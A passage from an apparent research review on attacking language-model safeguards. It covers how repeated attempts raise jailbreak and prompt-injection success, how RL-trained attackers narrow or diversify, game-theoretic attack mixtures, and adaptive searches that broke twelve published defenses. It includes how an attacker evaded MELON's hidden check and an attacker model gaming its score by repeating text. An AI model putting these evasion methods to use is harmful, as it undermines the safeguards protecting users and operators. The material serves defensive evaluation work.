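The formula assumes that each attempt is a new chance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some of their attempts in *Depth, Not Breadth* did not meet this assumption. They had repeatedly sent the same prompt to a model with random sampling turned off, so 100 attempts were equivalent to one. They turned sampling on and reran the whole experiment.

They then tested two defenses with 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests. SAGE asks the protected model to judge a request before answering it, while the other uses a separate classifier to screen requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAGE was vulnerable mainly to a deeper change in how the request was expressed, even when the prompt stayed the same on every attempt. The classifier was vulnerable mainly to new variations on each attempt. The most useful kind of change therefore depends on the defense, so an attacker who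 doesn't know the defense has a reason to mix both kinds.

The share of attempts that a defense stops can also be misleading. On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet after 100 attempts per request, SAGE had failed on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. This is likely because SAGE's verdict is randomly sampled from the model, so each repetition gives the attacker another chance. A deterministic classifier gives the same verdict on the same text, so its failures are concentrated on the same few requests.

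Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate, deterministic check for this reason, though they did not measure its effect on honest users. They also graded how serious the harmful answers were. When they counted only answers with specific, usable content, the number of requests broken under SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B fell by almost two thirds.

More attempts also mean more mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 63% of requests that never produced a harmful answer will appear broken after 100 attempts. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of repeated, unaltered requests, the judge model counted half of the requests as broken, a check that looked only for refusal phrases counted all of them, and an informal manual review counted about 42%.

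In Biroli's blind human check, reviewers agreed with only 14% of one judge model's verdicts of "harmful" and 79% of another's. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every apparent success by hand, which makes their high success rates more credible than rates based only on an automated judge.

### Repeated attempts on newer models

For newer models, some of the available figures come from prompt injection tests that used strong attacks rather than random text changes. These figures show how attack success grows with the number of attempts, but they don't compare random attackers with guided ones.

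The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had the same 4.7% chance, the success rate with 100 attempts would have been 99%, so some cases were much harder than others.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%. Repetition doesn't help if each attempt has no chance of success, although 200 failures cannot rule out a small chance.

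Random changes to the text may have become much less effective since 2024. The closest evidence is Franco's test, in which fixed disguises succeeded in only 0.04% of attempts against Claude Fable 5. If every request were equally hard, 1,000 attempts per request at that rate would still succeed on about a third of requests. The share would be lower if difficulty varied. These disguises also differ from the changes used in Best-of-N.

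According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.8 gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gives a single score. Readers can't use a single score to estimate how a persistent attacker would do.

### When guidance is worth its cost

The comparisons so far are by number of attempts, but some attempts cost more than others. Running Best-of-N with 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on about half of the requests. A guided attacker may use a second language model to write each prompt and a third to score the reply.

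If a guided attempt uses as many resources as c random ones, it is worth using only if its success rate on a request is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᶜ, where p is the success rate of one random attempt. This is the chance that at least one of c random attempts succeeds, and it is close to c times p when cp is small. With p = 1% and c = 10, the guided attempt needs a 9.6% success rate. With p = 20% and c = 5, it needs 67%, a little over three times the random rate.

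*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four families of jailbreak by the computing resources they use. Methods that write prompts were more efficient than those that optimize an attack numerically. Success leveled off for both as the attacker used more compute.

Software testers have studied this trade-off in more detail. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) divides a program's possible inputs into parts, where either every input in a part reveals the same error or none does. It compares a random tester, which takes one unit of time per test and may test the same part repeatedly, with a systematic tester, which takes c units per test but never tests a part twice.

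With 100 parts of equal size and c = 2, their model gives these results. The last row follows from their formulas.

| Time spent | Inputs covered by random tester | Inputs covered by systematic tester |
|---|---|---|
| 80 units | 55% | 40% |
| 160 units | 80% | 80% |
| 200 units | 87% | 100% |

Random testing is ahead early because its tests are cheap, but it slows down as it returns to parts it has already covered. Böhme and Paul proved an approximate upper limit on how much a systematic test can cost before random testing becomes the faster way to cover a share x of the inputs:

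c ≤ 1/(ex − ex²), where e ≈ 2.718.

For 90% coverage, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. This limit applies across all programs, but a particular program may have a lower one, such as about 2.5 for a program with 100 equal parts. The model also assumes an ideal systematic tester, whereas real methods have to work without the locations of the parts and will sometimes test the same part again.

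The order was reversed on GPT-4.1-mini, where random changes started behind ADV-LLM and later overtook it. The systematic tester eventually wins because it always covers something new. ADV-LLM could keep repeating a style of attack that did not work on the remaining requests. In both cases, the method that kept reaching new weaknesses eventually won, whether or not it was random.

Böhme and Paul suggest starting with random testing and switching to systematic testing once the latter is expected to find more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, this combination did about as well as the better of the two methods or outperformed both. An attacker could do the same by using quick random attempts to break the easy requests and saving slower guided ones for the rest.

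### The dispute over adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing uses a little guidance. Before each test, it generates several random inputs and runs the one least similar to all previous tests. Inputs that make a program fail are often close together, so spreading tests out should find a failure sooner.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, found that the method rarely justified its extra computing time. They used 3,727 programs with artificial faults and nearly ten trillion tests. On a program that classifies triangles, ordinary random testing found one fault in an average of 10.3 milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes, although the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of tests they needed. Most of the extra time went into comparing each new candidate with every earlier test, so the total number of comparisons grew with the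 square of the number of tests.

In a more favorable case, the guidance doubles the chance of finding the fault. With ten candidates per test, running the program would then have to take about 165,000 times as long as one comparison for the guidance to be worthwhile.

Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, rejected conclusions drawn from artificial faults in general and argued that researchers should test software containing mistakes made by real programmers. This objection limits what the study can show about how often real faults occur, but it doesn't affect the calculation of how quickly comparisons accumulate.

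Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, accept the criticism that choosing tests this way takes too much computation, and they remove most of that computation. Their method keeps a running count of the short sequences in earlier tests, then picks the candidate that would make the counts most varied. The work for each candidate no longer grows with the number of earlier tests. For the method to be worthwhile in the same favorable case, running the program needs to take only about ten times as long as one of these calculations.

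In tests on six web applications, the method reached four times as many unique parts of the applications as random testing and 3.5 times as many as the older adaptive method. Running a test on these applications took about a thousand times as long as the calculation. The figures measure how much of each application the tests reached, not how many real faults they found, so Meyer's objection still partly applies.

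Attacks on large language models are more like the web applications than the triangle program, because querying the model takes much more time and computation than a simple calculation. Keeping a few counts, as the planner in Amazon's competition did, adds almost no time or computation to an attempt, but guidance from another large model can easily double both.

### When failed attempts have consequences

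The figures for Best-of-N assume that failed attempts cost only time and money. In practice, an operator may notice a failure and close the account or fix the weakness. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attacker gets to try again with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding up the chances of succeeding on each successive attempt gives

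p + p(1 − p)(1 − d) + p[(1 − p)(1 − d)]² + … = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

The table compares a low-effort attack that works 1% of the time with another that works 20% of the time. Each attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or a failure ends the campaign.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Cheap attack eventually succeeds | Better attack eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
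| 0.1% | 91% | over 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 9% | 71% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |

Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the campaign with probability d. When p is small and d equals p, the attacker eventually succeeds about half the time. When d is much larger than p, a large budget helps the attacker little. At d = 50%, for example, many random attempts are only about twice as likely to succeed as a single one.

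Detection protects hard requests most. In the earlier example, where p was 1% for half of the requests and 0.01% for the rest, 10,000 attempts per request broke 82% of all requests. If each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign against that request, the attacker breaks only 26%, nearly all of them from the easy half.

Guided attackers also lose some of their advantage if they have to practice on the real target. Suppose the guided attack takes 20 failed probes to develop, and each probe has a 10% chance of ending the campaign. The attacker gets through the probing only 12% of the time, which reduces the overall chance of success from 71% to about 9%, roughly the same as for the random attack. If each probe has only a 1% chance of ending the campaign, the guided attack still succeeds more often, 79% of the time compared with 50% for the random attack. If that chance is 50%, the guided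 attacker almost never gets through the probing, so the random attack does better even though it succeeds only 2% of the time. An attacker who can develop the guided attack on a copy of the defense avoids these losses.

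## Why trained attackers narrow, and how varied opponents widen them

Training a language model to write guided attacks is one way to develop them away from the real target. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an attack, receives a reward based on how well it worked, and changes slightly so that well-rewarded attacks become more likely. Repeating this many times can produce a strong attacker, but often one that relies on a few kinds of attack, whereas a random mixture keeps using every attack on its list.

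### Why rewarding success reduces variety

Against a fixed defense, a mixture of attacks is no more likely to succeed on a single attempt than the best attack in it. Training that rewards only success on each attempt therefore pushes the attacker toward that one attack, even if others are nearly as good.

Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model produces attack y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximize

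average reward − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one attack to another cannot raise the total, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every attack. Rearranging gives

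new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

This is Hedge's rule with 1/β in place of the learning rate. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory and reports that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

If one attack's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the formula multiplies the odds in its favor by exp(0.1/β). Suppose the starting model uses the better attack 10% of the time and the worse one 90%.

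| β | Change in the odds | Share of the better attack after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | × 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.05 | × 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.02 | × 148 | 94% |
| 0.005 | × 5 × 10⁸ | over 99.999% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such a penalty prevents complete collapse, because every option the starting model might choose keeps some probability. But with β = 0.005, the worse attack in this example would appear about once in 54 million attempts, so a red team would almost certainly never see it.

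*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes attackers to narrow, and that the penalty only opposes this push. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common successes receive less reward. Without a penalty, the attacker then uses each attack in proportion to its original reward. For example, it would use two attacks with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7 about 53% and 47% of the time.

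When two attacks earn the same reward, the formula keeps their starting proportions, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that an attacker can still narrow. If every success earns 1 and every failure 0, the ideal result is the starting model with its failures removed. When β is small, a network that cannot represent this distribution exactly will tend toward one it can represent, which may contain very few different outputs.

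The figures in the table are only illustrative, because real training rescales the rewards and usually stops before reaching the optimum. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the attacker write several attacks for the same request, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, its reward of 1 becomes 3.9. If eight succeed, each successful attack's reward stays at 1. The same β can therefore have very different effects depending on how many attacks succeed.

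GRPO also learns only from attacks that the model writes. Once the model stops trying a kind of attack, it gets no evidence that the attack would work, just as the planner in Amazon's competition got no new results for attacks it had dropped.

### Narrowing in Microsoft's attackers

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained attackers with AdvGRPO, a version of GRPO, in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). A judge model scored how fully the target's reply met a harmful request and whether the attacker stayed on topic.

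After training, the best attacker broke 90% and 91% of the requests in two standard collections on GPT-4.1, up from 59% and 60%. It was built on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and held conversations of up to five turns. It also broke between 82% and 93% of the requests on three models that it had not trained against. Attackers that were not trained this way and only had their tendency to refuse removed broke at most 55% of the requests on GPT-4.1.

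The attacks became less varied as training went on. In the samples that Bullwinkel and colleagues inspected, the attacker almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel and changed only the phrasing.

They tried two remedies that act on token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next piece of text. One added a reward for uncertainty in the first five tokens of an attack whenever entropy fell too low. The other, OPEFO, rebalanced the training updates so they would not steadily lower entropy. The table compares three attackers after 200 training steps, using eight attacks per request. Text overlap measures shared wording, and difference in meaning compares numerical representations of the texts.

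| | No remedy | Entropy reward | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Text overlap (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy reward lowered the success rate by ten percentage points and mostly changed the cover story, for example from a novel to a documentary or a training course. A slightly larger reward made the attacks incoherent. OPEFO made almost no difference to variety. Both remedies encourage varied wording, but an attacker can word the same strategy in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, varying the attacker's instructions, or training against a diverse set of defenders. They did not test these ideas.

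They also alternated between training the attacker and training a defender, a smaller Qwen2.5 model. The table shows how often harmful prompts from four test collections succeeded against the defender. AdvGame is another method that trains an attacker and a defender together.

| Test collection | Untrained defender | AdvGRPO | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
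| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 10.3% |

The defender remained weak against DAN, a collection of jailbreaks people had shared online, which differ from the training attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the attacker's lack of variety may be the reason. AdvGame did better on DAN with a smaller attacker, so training an attacker and defender together doesn't necessarily leave this weakness. But they did not measure how varied AdvGame's attacks were, so the comparison can't confirm their explanation.

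### A reproduction with three runs

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce the narrowing with a different defender (Phi-4-mini), a reward for success alone, and a much weaker penalty (β = 0.005, compared with 0.1 in AdvGRPO). Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. A separate model converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Tava then calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the untrained attacker's average. The success rates below are for the first attack on each request, against the original defender.

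| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety remaining | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Variety remaining, attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Requests broken before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests broken after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The second row matters because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to get more similar numbers. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the measured loss of variety but doesn't remove it.

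Variety rose before it fell, reaching 141% of its starting level after one update in Run 1 and 166% after two updates in Run 2, possibly because the attacker tries new approaches before it learns which ones work. Anyone who had stopped at that point would have concluded that training made attacks more varied.

Tava also had a program sort successful attacks into seven families. The share that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. By the last update, the most common family accounted for 79% of successes in Run 1 but only 32% in Run 3, where three other families were also common. Run 3 therefore lost variety within individual requests but did not settle on a single strategy.

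Some of the statistics may be too favorable, because Tava ended the runs after seeing that variety had fallen below the planned threshold of 75%, and all the measurements use the same 26 requests. The experiment also had no run with a frozen defender, so it cannot show whether training the two sides together caused the narrowing.

The narrowing didn't reduce success against the original defender. By the end of training, each of the three attackers broke all 26 requests at least once in eight attempts, compared with 15% to 23% before training. Losing variety matters more when the defender responds. A defender that learned to stop the most common family would block about four fifths of the successful attacks in Run 1 and about a third in Run 3, at least until the attacker retrained.

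Neither Tava nor Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their trained attackers with a random mixture of simple attacks. Their results support part of the case for mixtures, that training for success can remove variety, but do not show that a mixture would have done better. In the test by Feng and colleagues, random text changes outperformed one trained attacker but did worse than another whose training had encouraged variety.

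### Retraining the target

If a fixed target lets the attacker keep repeating one kind of attack, changing the target can stop the repetition. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) began with an attacker already trained for variety using a GFlowNet. This method tries to produce attacks in the proportions given by the exponential formula, without favoring the best ones any further. In practice the attacker still concentrated on attacks that were easy to find. The paper's printed examples are all requests for a particular person's address or whereabouts.

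Their method works in rounds. After each round of training the attacker, they train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, so that those attacks stop earning rewards. They then reset the attacker, delete its stored results and begin again. At the end, they train a final attacker on the successful attacks from all the rounds.

The comparison used two copies of a target, one trained to refuse attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet attacker and the other trained to refuse attacks from Active Attacks. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the first copy, while the ordinary attacker succeeded only 0.07% of the time against the second. Retraining the target added about 6% to the training time.

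Yun and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but that ratio depends heavily on how close the smaller rate is to zero. The 31-percentage-point gap is more informative. It shows that the ordinary attacker missed many weaknesses, even though both methods had the same number of attempts to learn from.

Yun and colleagues also used 1,024 attacks found on a target with 1.5 billion parameters to train nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. Those models then resisted over 97% of the attacks from all the methods tested. An automated classifier labeled replies as harmful or not, so its mistakes affect these figures.

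Each round's attacker can still specialize. The variety comes from removing the reward for old attacks and combining the results of all rounds. A3, the tool that automates attacks on image classifiers, similarly chooses each new attack using only the images that earlier attacks failed on. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, variety leveled off after about five rounds.

They also found that distance between texts can be a misleading measure of variety, because attacks that were far apart were often requests for the same kind of harm. They therefore counted categories of harm as well. Tava's main measure could overstate variety for the same reason.

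### GPT-Red and its many defenders

In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger attacker in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026). The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and trained it mainly to write prompt injections, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

Each training exercise gives the defender an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and gives the attacker a harmful goal. The attacker may change one piece of untrusted material, such as a search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the defender's reactions before submitting a final version. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward if the final attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. Both models then learn from the result.

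In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding many defenders, especially ones resistant to different attacks, encouraged it to look for each defender's particular weakness. Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. It did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to narrow. The paper gives no figures for these comparisons, so the size of the effect is unclear.

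To test whether attacks were specialized, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had fitted them to particular defenders.

The defenders must vary, and the attacker must also be able to tell them apart. Suppose an attacker has three attacks and meets two defenders equally often.

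| Attack | First defender | Second defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized for the first | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Specialized for the second | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| General | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An attacker that trains only against the first defender learns only the first attack. An attacker that trains against both defenders but cannot tell them apart does best with the general attack, so it also learns only one attack. If an attacker can identify the defender by testing drafts, it can use the specialized attack for that defender and succeed 90% of the time. GPT-Red can test drafts, which may be why its attacks became more varied when defenders were added.

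When both sides trained together, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to stop an approach and recovered when the attacker found another. But the two sides were not simply repeating the same cycle of strategies, because later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, including old ones. The attacker was therefore learning new methods without forgetting earlier ones.

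Wallace and colleagues also measured how much the feedback helps. They gave a language model with no special attack training a fixed number of queries to a defender, and had it make its attempts either independently or in sequence, where it could learn from earlier replies. For the same number of queries, the sequential attacker broke a larger share of test cases at least once, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose.

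This is direct evidence that adapting works better than making repeated independent attempts against a fixed defense. It doesn't show whether adapting also beats a random mixture, because the independent attempts all came from the same model with the same instructions. A list of attacks with different weaknesses might have done better than that model did alone.

In scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, the fully trained GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants had. In ten simulated data theft tasks, GPT-5.5 matched it on the easy ones but then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to make progress. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an AI system that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including lowering the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

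After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against it succeeded in the competition scenarios. Because of that training, this result is stronger evidence of resistance to GPT-Red than of resistance to a new kind of attacker. None of the competition's human attacks worked on GPT-5.6, but people had written them for earlier models. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

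### Combining mixing and learning

An attacker can also use training to improve a mixture. The double oracle method, which Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, credit to McMahan and colleagues (2003), starts with a short list of attacks and a short list of defenses. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the best mixture for each side, using only the options on the lists.
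2. For each side, find the best response to the other side's mixture, whether or not it is on the list.
3. Add these responses to the lists, measure the missing success rates, and start again. Stop when neither side can improve.

Suppose the lists begin with attacks A and B and settings a and b from the worked table, where the value is 45%.

The attacker now trains against the defender's mixture and finds attack E, which succeeds 60% of the time in both settings. Meanwhile, the defender looks for a response to the even mixture of A and B and finds setting c. This setting stops A completely but lets B succeed 60% of the time, so that mixture's success rate falls to 30%. Both sides then measure how E does in setting c and add E and c to the table.

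| Attacker's choice | Setting a | Setting b | Setting c | Guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack B | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Attack E | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Even mixture of A and B | 45% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Even mixture of B and E | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The attacker's best mixture is now an even choice between B and E, which guarantees a 40% success rate. The defender's best mixture is an even choice between settings b and c. Against that mixture, B and E each succeed 40% of the time and A only 35%, so the attacker stops using A. If another search finds no attack that exceeds 40% against the defender's mixture, and no setting that holds the attacker's mixture below 40%, the method has found the best mixtures for the full game.

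The newly trained attack was the best response to the old defense, but using it alone would guarantee only 20%, while the old mixture guaranteed 30%. Combining the new attack with one of the old ones guaranteed more than either the new attack alone or the old mixture. An attacker who discards earlier attacks after each round of training loses this advantage.

The searches also show how far the current answer could be from the final one. After the first round, the attacker's best response earned 60% and the defender's best response held the attacker to 30%, so the value of the full game had to be between them. After the second round, both figures were 40%, so the value is 40%. These limits are reliable only if each search finds the best response.

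When it does, and the number of options is finite, the method always reaches a solution of the full game, though it may have to list every option first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best mixture uses all three moves, so the lists must include all of them. The method saves work when the best mixture needs only a few options out of a very large number.

### Policy-space response oracles

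In most realistic games, nobody can check every possible response. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced the exact search with reinforcement learning. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), fills the lists with policies, which specify what to do in every situation. It trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other side's current mixture, estimates the missing payoffs by simulation, and computes new mixtures.

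The choice of opponents determines what the new policy learns. Training only against the opponent's latest policy can produce an attacker that beats that policy and little else. Fictitious play trains against all earlier policies equally often. The double oracle method draws earlier policies with the probabilities in the best mixture, so it uses strong defenses more often and drops useless ones.

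Lanctot and colleagues warn that training only against the best mixture can also be too narrow, because the policy is never trained against defenses the mixture leaves out and may do badly against them. They therefore gave every policy on the list a small minimum probability. For the same reason, an attacker might keep a little weight on attack C from the earlier worked table.

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, applied the approach to a simulated network of ten servers. At each step, the attacker can probe one server. The first probe of a server has a 4.9% chance of taking it over, and the tenth has a 39% chance if the first nine failed. The defender can restore a server, which erases the attacker's progress on it but takes it offline for seven steps. The defender can't see which servers the attacker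 controls.

Both lists began with simple fixed rules, such as probing a random server at regular intervals. Eghtesad and colleagues then alternated between computing mixtures and training a neural network to respond to them. The payoffs settled after about four rounds of training per side, or about six hours in total.

The starting rules had little effect on the outcome. With the same settings, the attacker's final payoff was between 46 and 49 starting from the simple rules, and between 46 and 51 when both lists began with only the rule "do nothing". In this game, training could make up for a poor initial list. That is less certain for attacks on language models, where a training method that narrows may keep finding the same kind of attack.

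The searches take much more computation on larger networks. *CyGym* (2025) also starts from small sets of simple or random policies, but uses a guided search because there are so many possible actions. Lanier and Vorobeychik add a model that ranks the devices in a network and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. The number kept grows with the logarithm of the network's size, which made it practical to simulate 20,000 devices.

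Replacing an exact search with training also removes the guarantee that the method will reach a solution. If the trained attacker misses a strong attack, the payoffs can settle too early and the defense will look safer than it is. This is more likely when the attacker is narrow. Training several attackers from different starting points, or rewarding them for finding different strategies, could reduce the risk but would require more training in every round.

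## When adaptive attackers win

An attacker who uses a random mixture ignores how the defense reacts, which is a serious handicap if the defense never changes and its reactions reveal useful information. An adaptive attacker can find the best of the simple attacks and use only that one, or write a new attack for a weakness that none of them exploits. On a single attempt, a new attack that is better than every attack in the mixture will also be better than the mixture.

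### What feedback is worth

Suppose an attack works only if five of its features are right, and each feature has four possible versions. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so an attacker who guesses at random needs 1,024 attempts on average. If the defense's reaction reveals how many features are right, the attacker can change one feature at a time and finish within 16 attempts, over 60 times fewer than with random guessing. If it reveals only whether the whole attack worked, the attacker can avoid repeating failures but still needs about 512 attempts on average, half as many as with random guessing.

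Nasr and colleagues write that their search for prompt injections would essentially become a random search if the score showed only success or failure. They therefore gave the attacking model the target's written output and a score from 1 to 10 from another model acting as critic.

An attacker needs less information to choose from a short list of attacks than to invent a new one. For example, the planner in Amazon's competition learned which of its attacks worked best from a record of successes and failures. Partial feedback matters most when the attacker has to invent something new.

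### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the strongest evidence for adaptive attackers. They attacked twelve defenses for language models and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defenses add protective instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks. The rest filter inputs or outputs, or run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

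The researchers used four attack methods:

- **Gradients.** The attack uses the model's internals to choose replacement words. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable for text and used it on only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes an attack, sees the output and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds. Training then favors whatever scored well.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The program deliberately keeps attempts that differ from one another, so this adaptive attacker has some variety built in.
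- **People.** More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best, so no method faced all twelve.

They tested most of the prompt injection defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed injection with the search. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs a hidden check, and the other four defenses are filters.

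| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed injection | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, yet the search succeeded in at least about half of the scenarios. On Gemini, successful searches typically needed only 13 to 46 queries. PIGuard was the most effective defense on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

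Nasr and colleagues report that attack success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with a fixed injection to above 95% with an adaptive search. Both figures depend on the model. The 1% was for Spotlighting on a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections, and the search stayed well below 95% on GPT-5 Mini. But the search beat the fixed injection in every combination of model and defense.

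The training-based defenses did no better. Fixed injections succeeded 2% of the time against one of them, MetaSecAlign, while the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning broke Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense, on every request and StruQ, an injection defense, in every case tested. It also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a protective prompt optimized against known attacks.

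Adaptive attacks can succeed more often when the attacker has details of the defense, as happened with MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about this check. When the researchers gave the attacking model full details of the defense, it found attacks that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

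An attacker can also fail for a long time before finding a weakness. Against Data Sentinel, which also relies on a hidden check, the reinforcement learning attacker scored poorly until midway through training, when it found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester who had stopped early would have overrated the defense.

Automated scores can also mislead the attacker. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating text, which revealed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, so such errors do not explain the high success rates.

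Newer results on jailbreaks also show that some defenses hardly reduce an adaptive attacker's success rate. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested the learning attacker AutoDAN-Turbo. It succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended agent, 97.9% with the filter Llama Guard 3, and 93.4% with the defense SafeHarbor. The success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, fell further, from 50% to 39.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 35.2% with SafeHarbor.

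### People compared with automated search

Human contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one contestant succeeded in each.

The search's 69% and the people's combined 100% are not directly comparable, because the search ran once per scenario while up to several hundred people worked on each. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Most of the gap between 69% and 100% therefore comes from pooling many people's attempts.

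Each person was adapting, but the pooled result combines the successes of different attackers. Most individual submissions failed. In the challenge protected by MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six models tested. Nasr and colleagues expect that running the search several times independently would also improve it, because its results varied widely between runs.

### The missing random mixture

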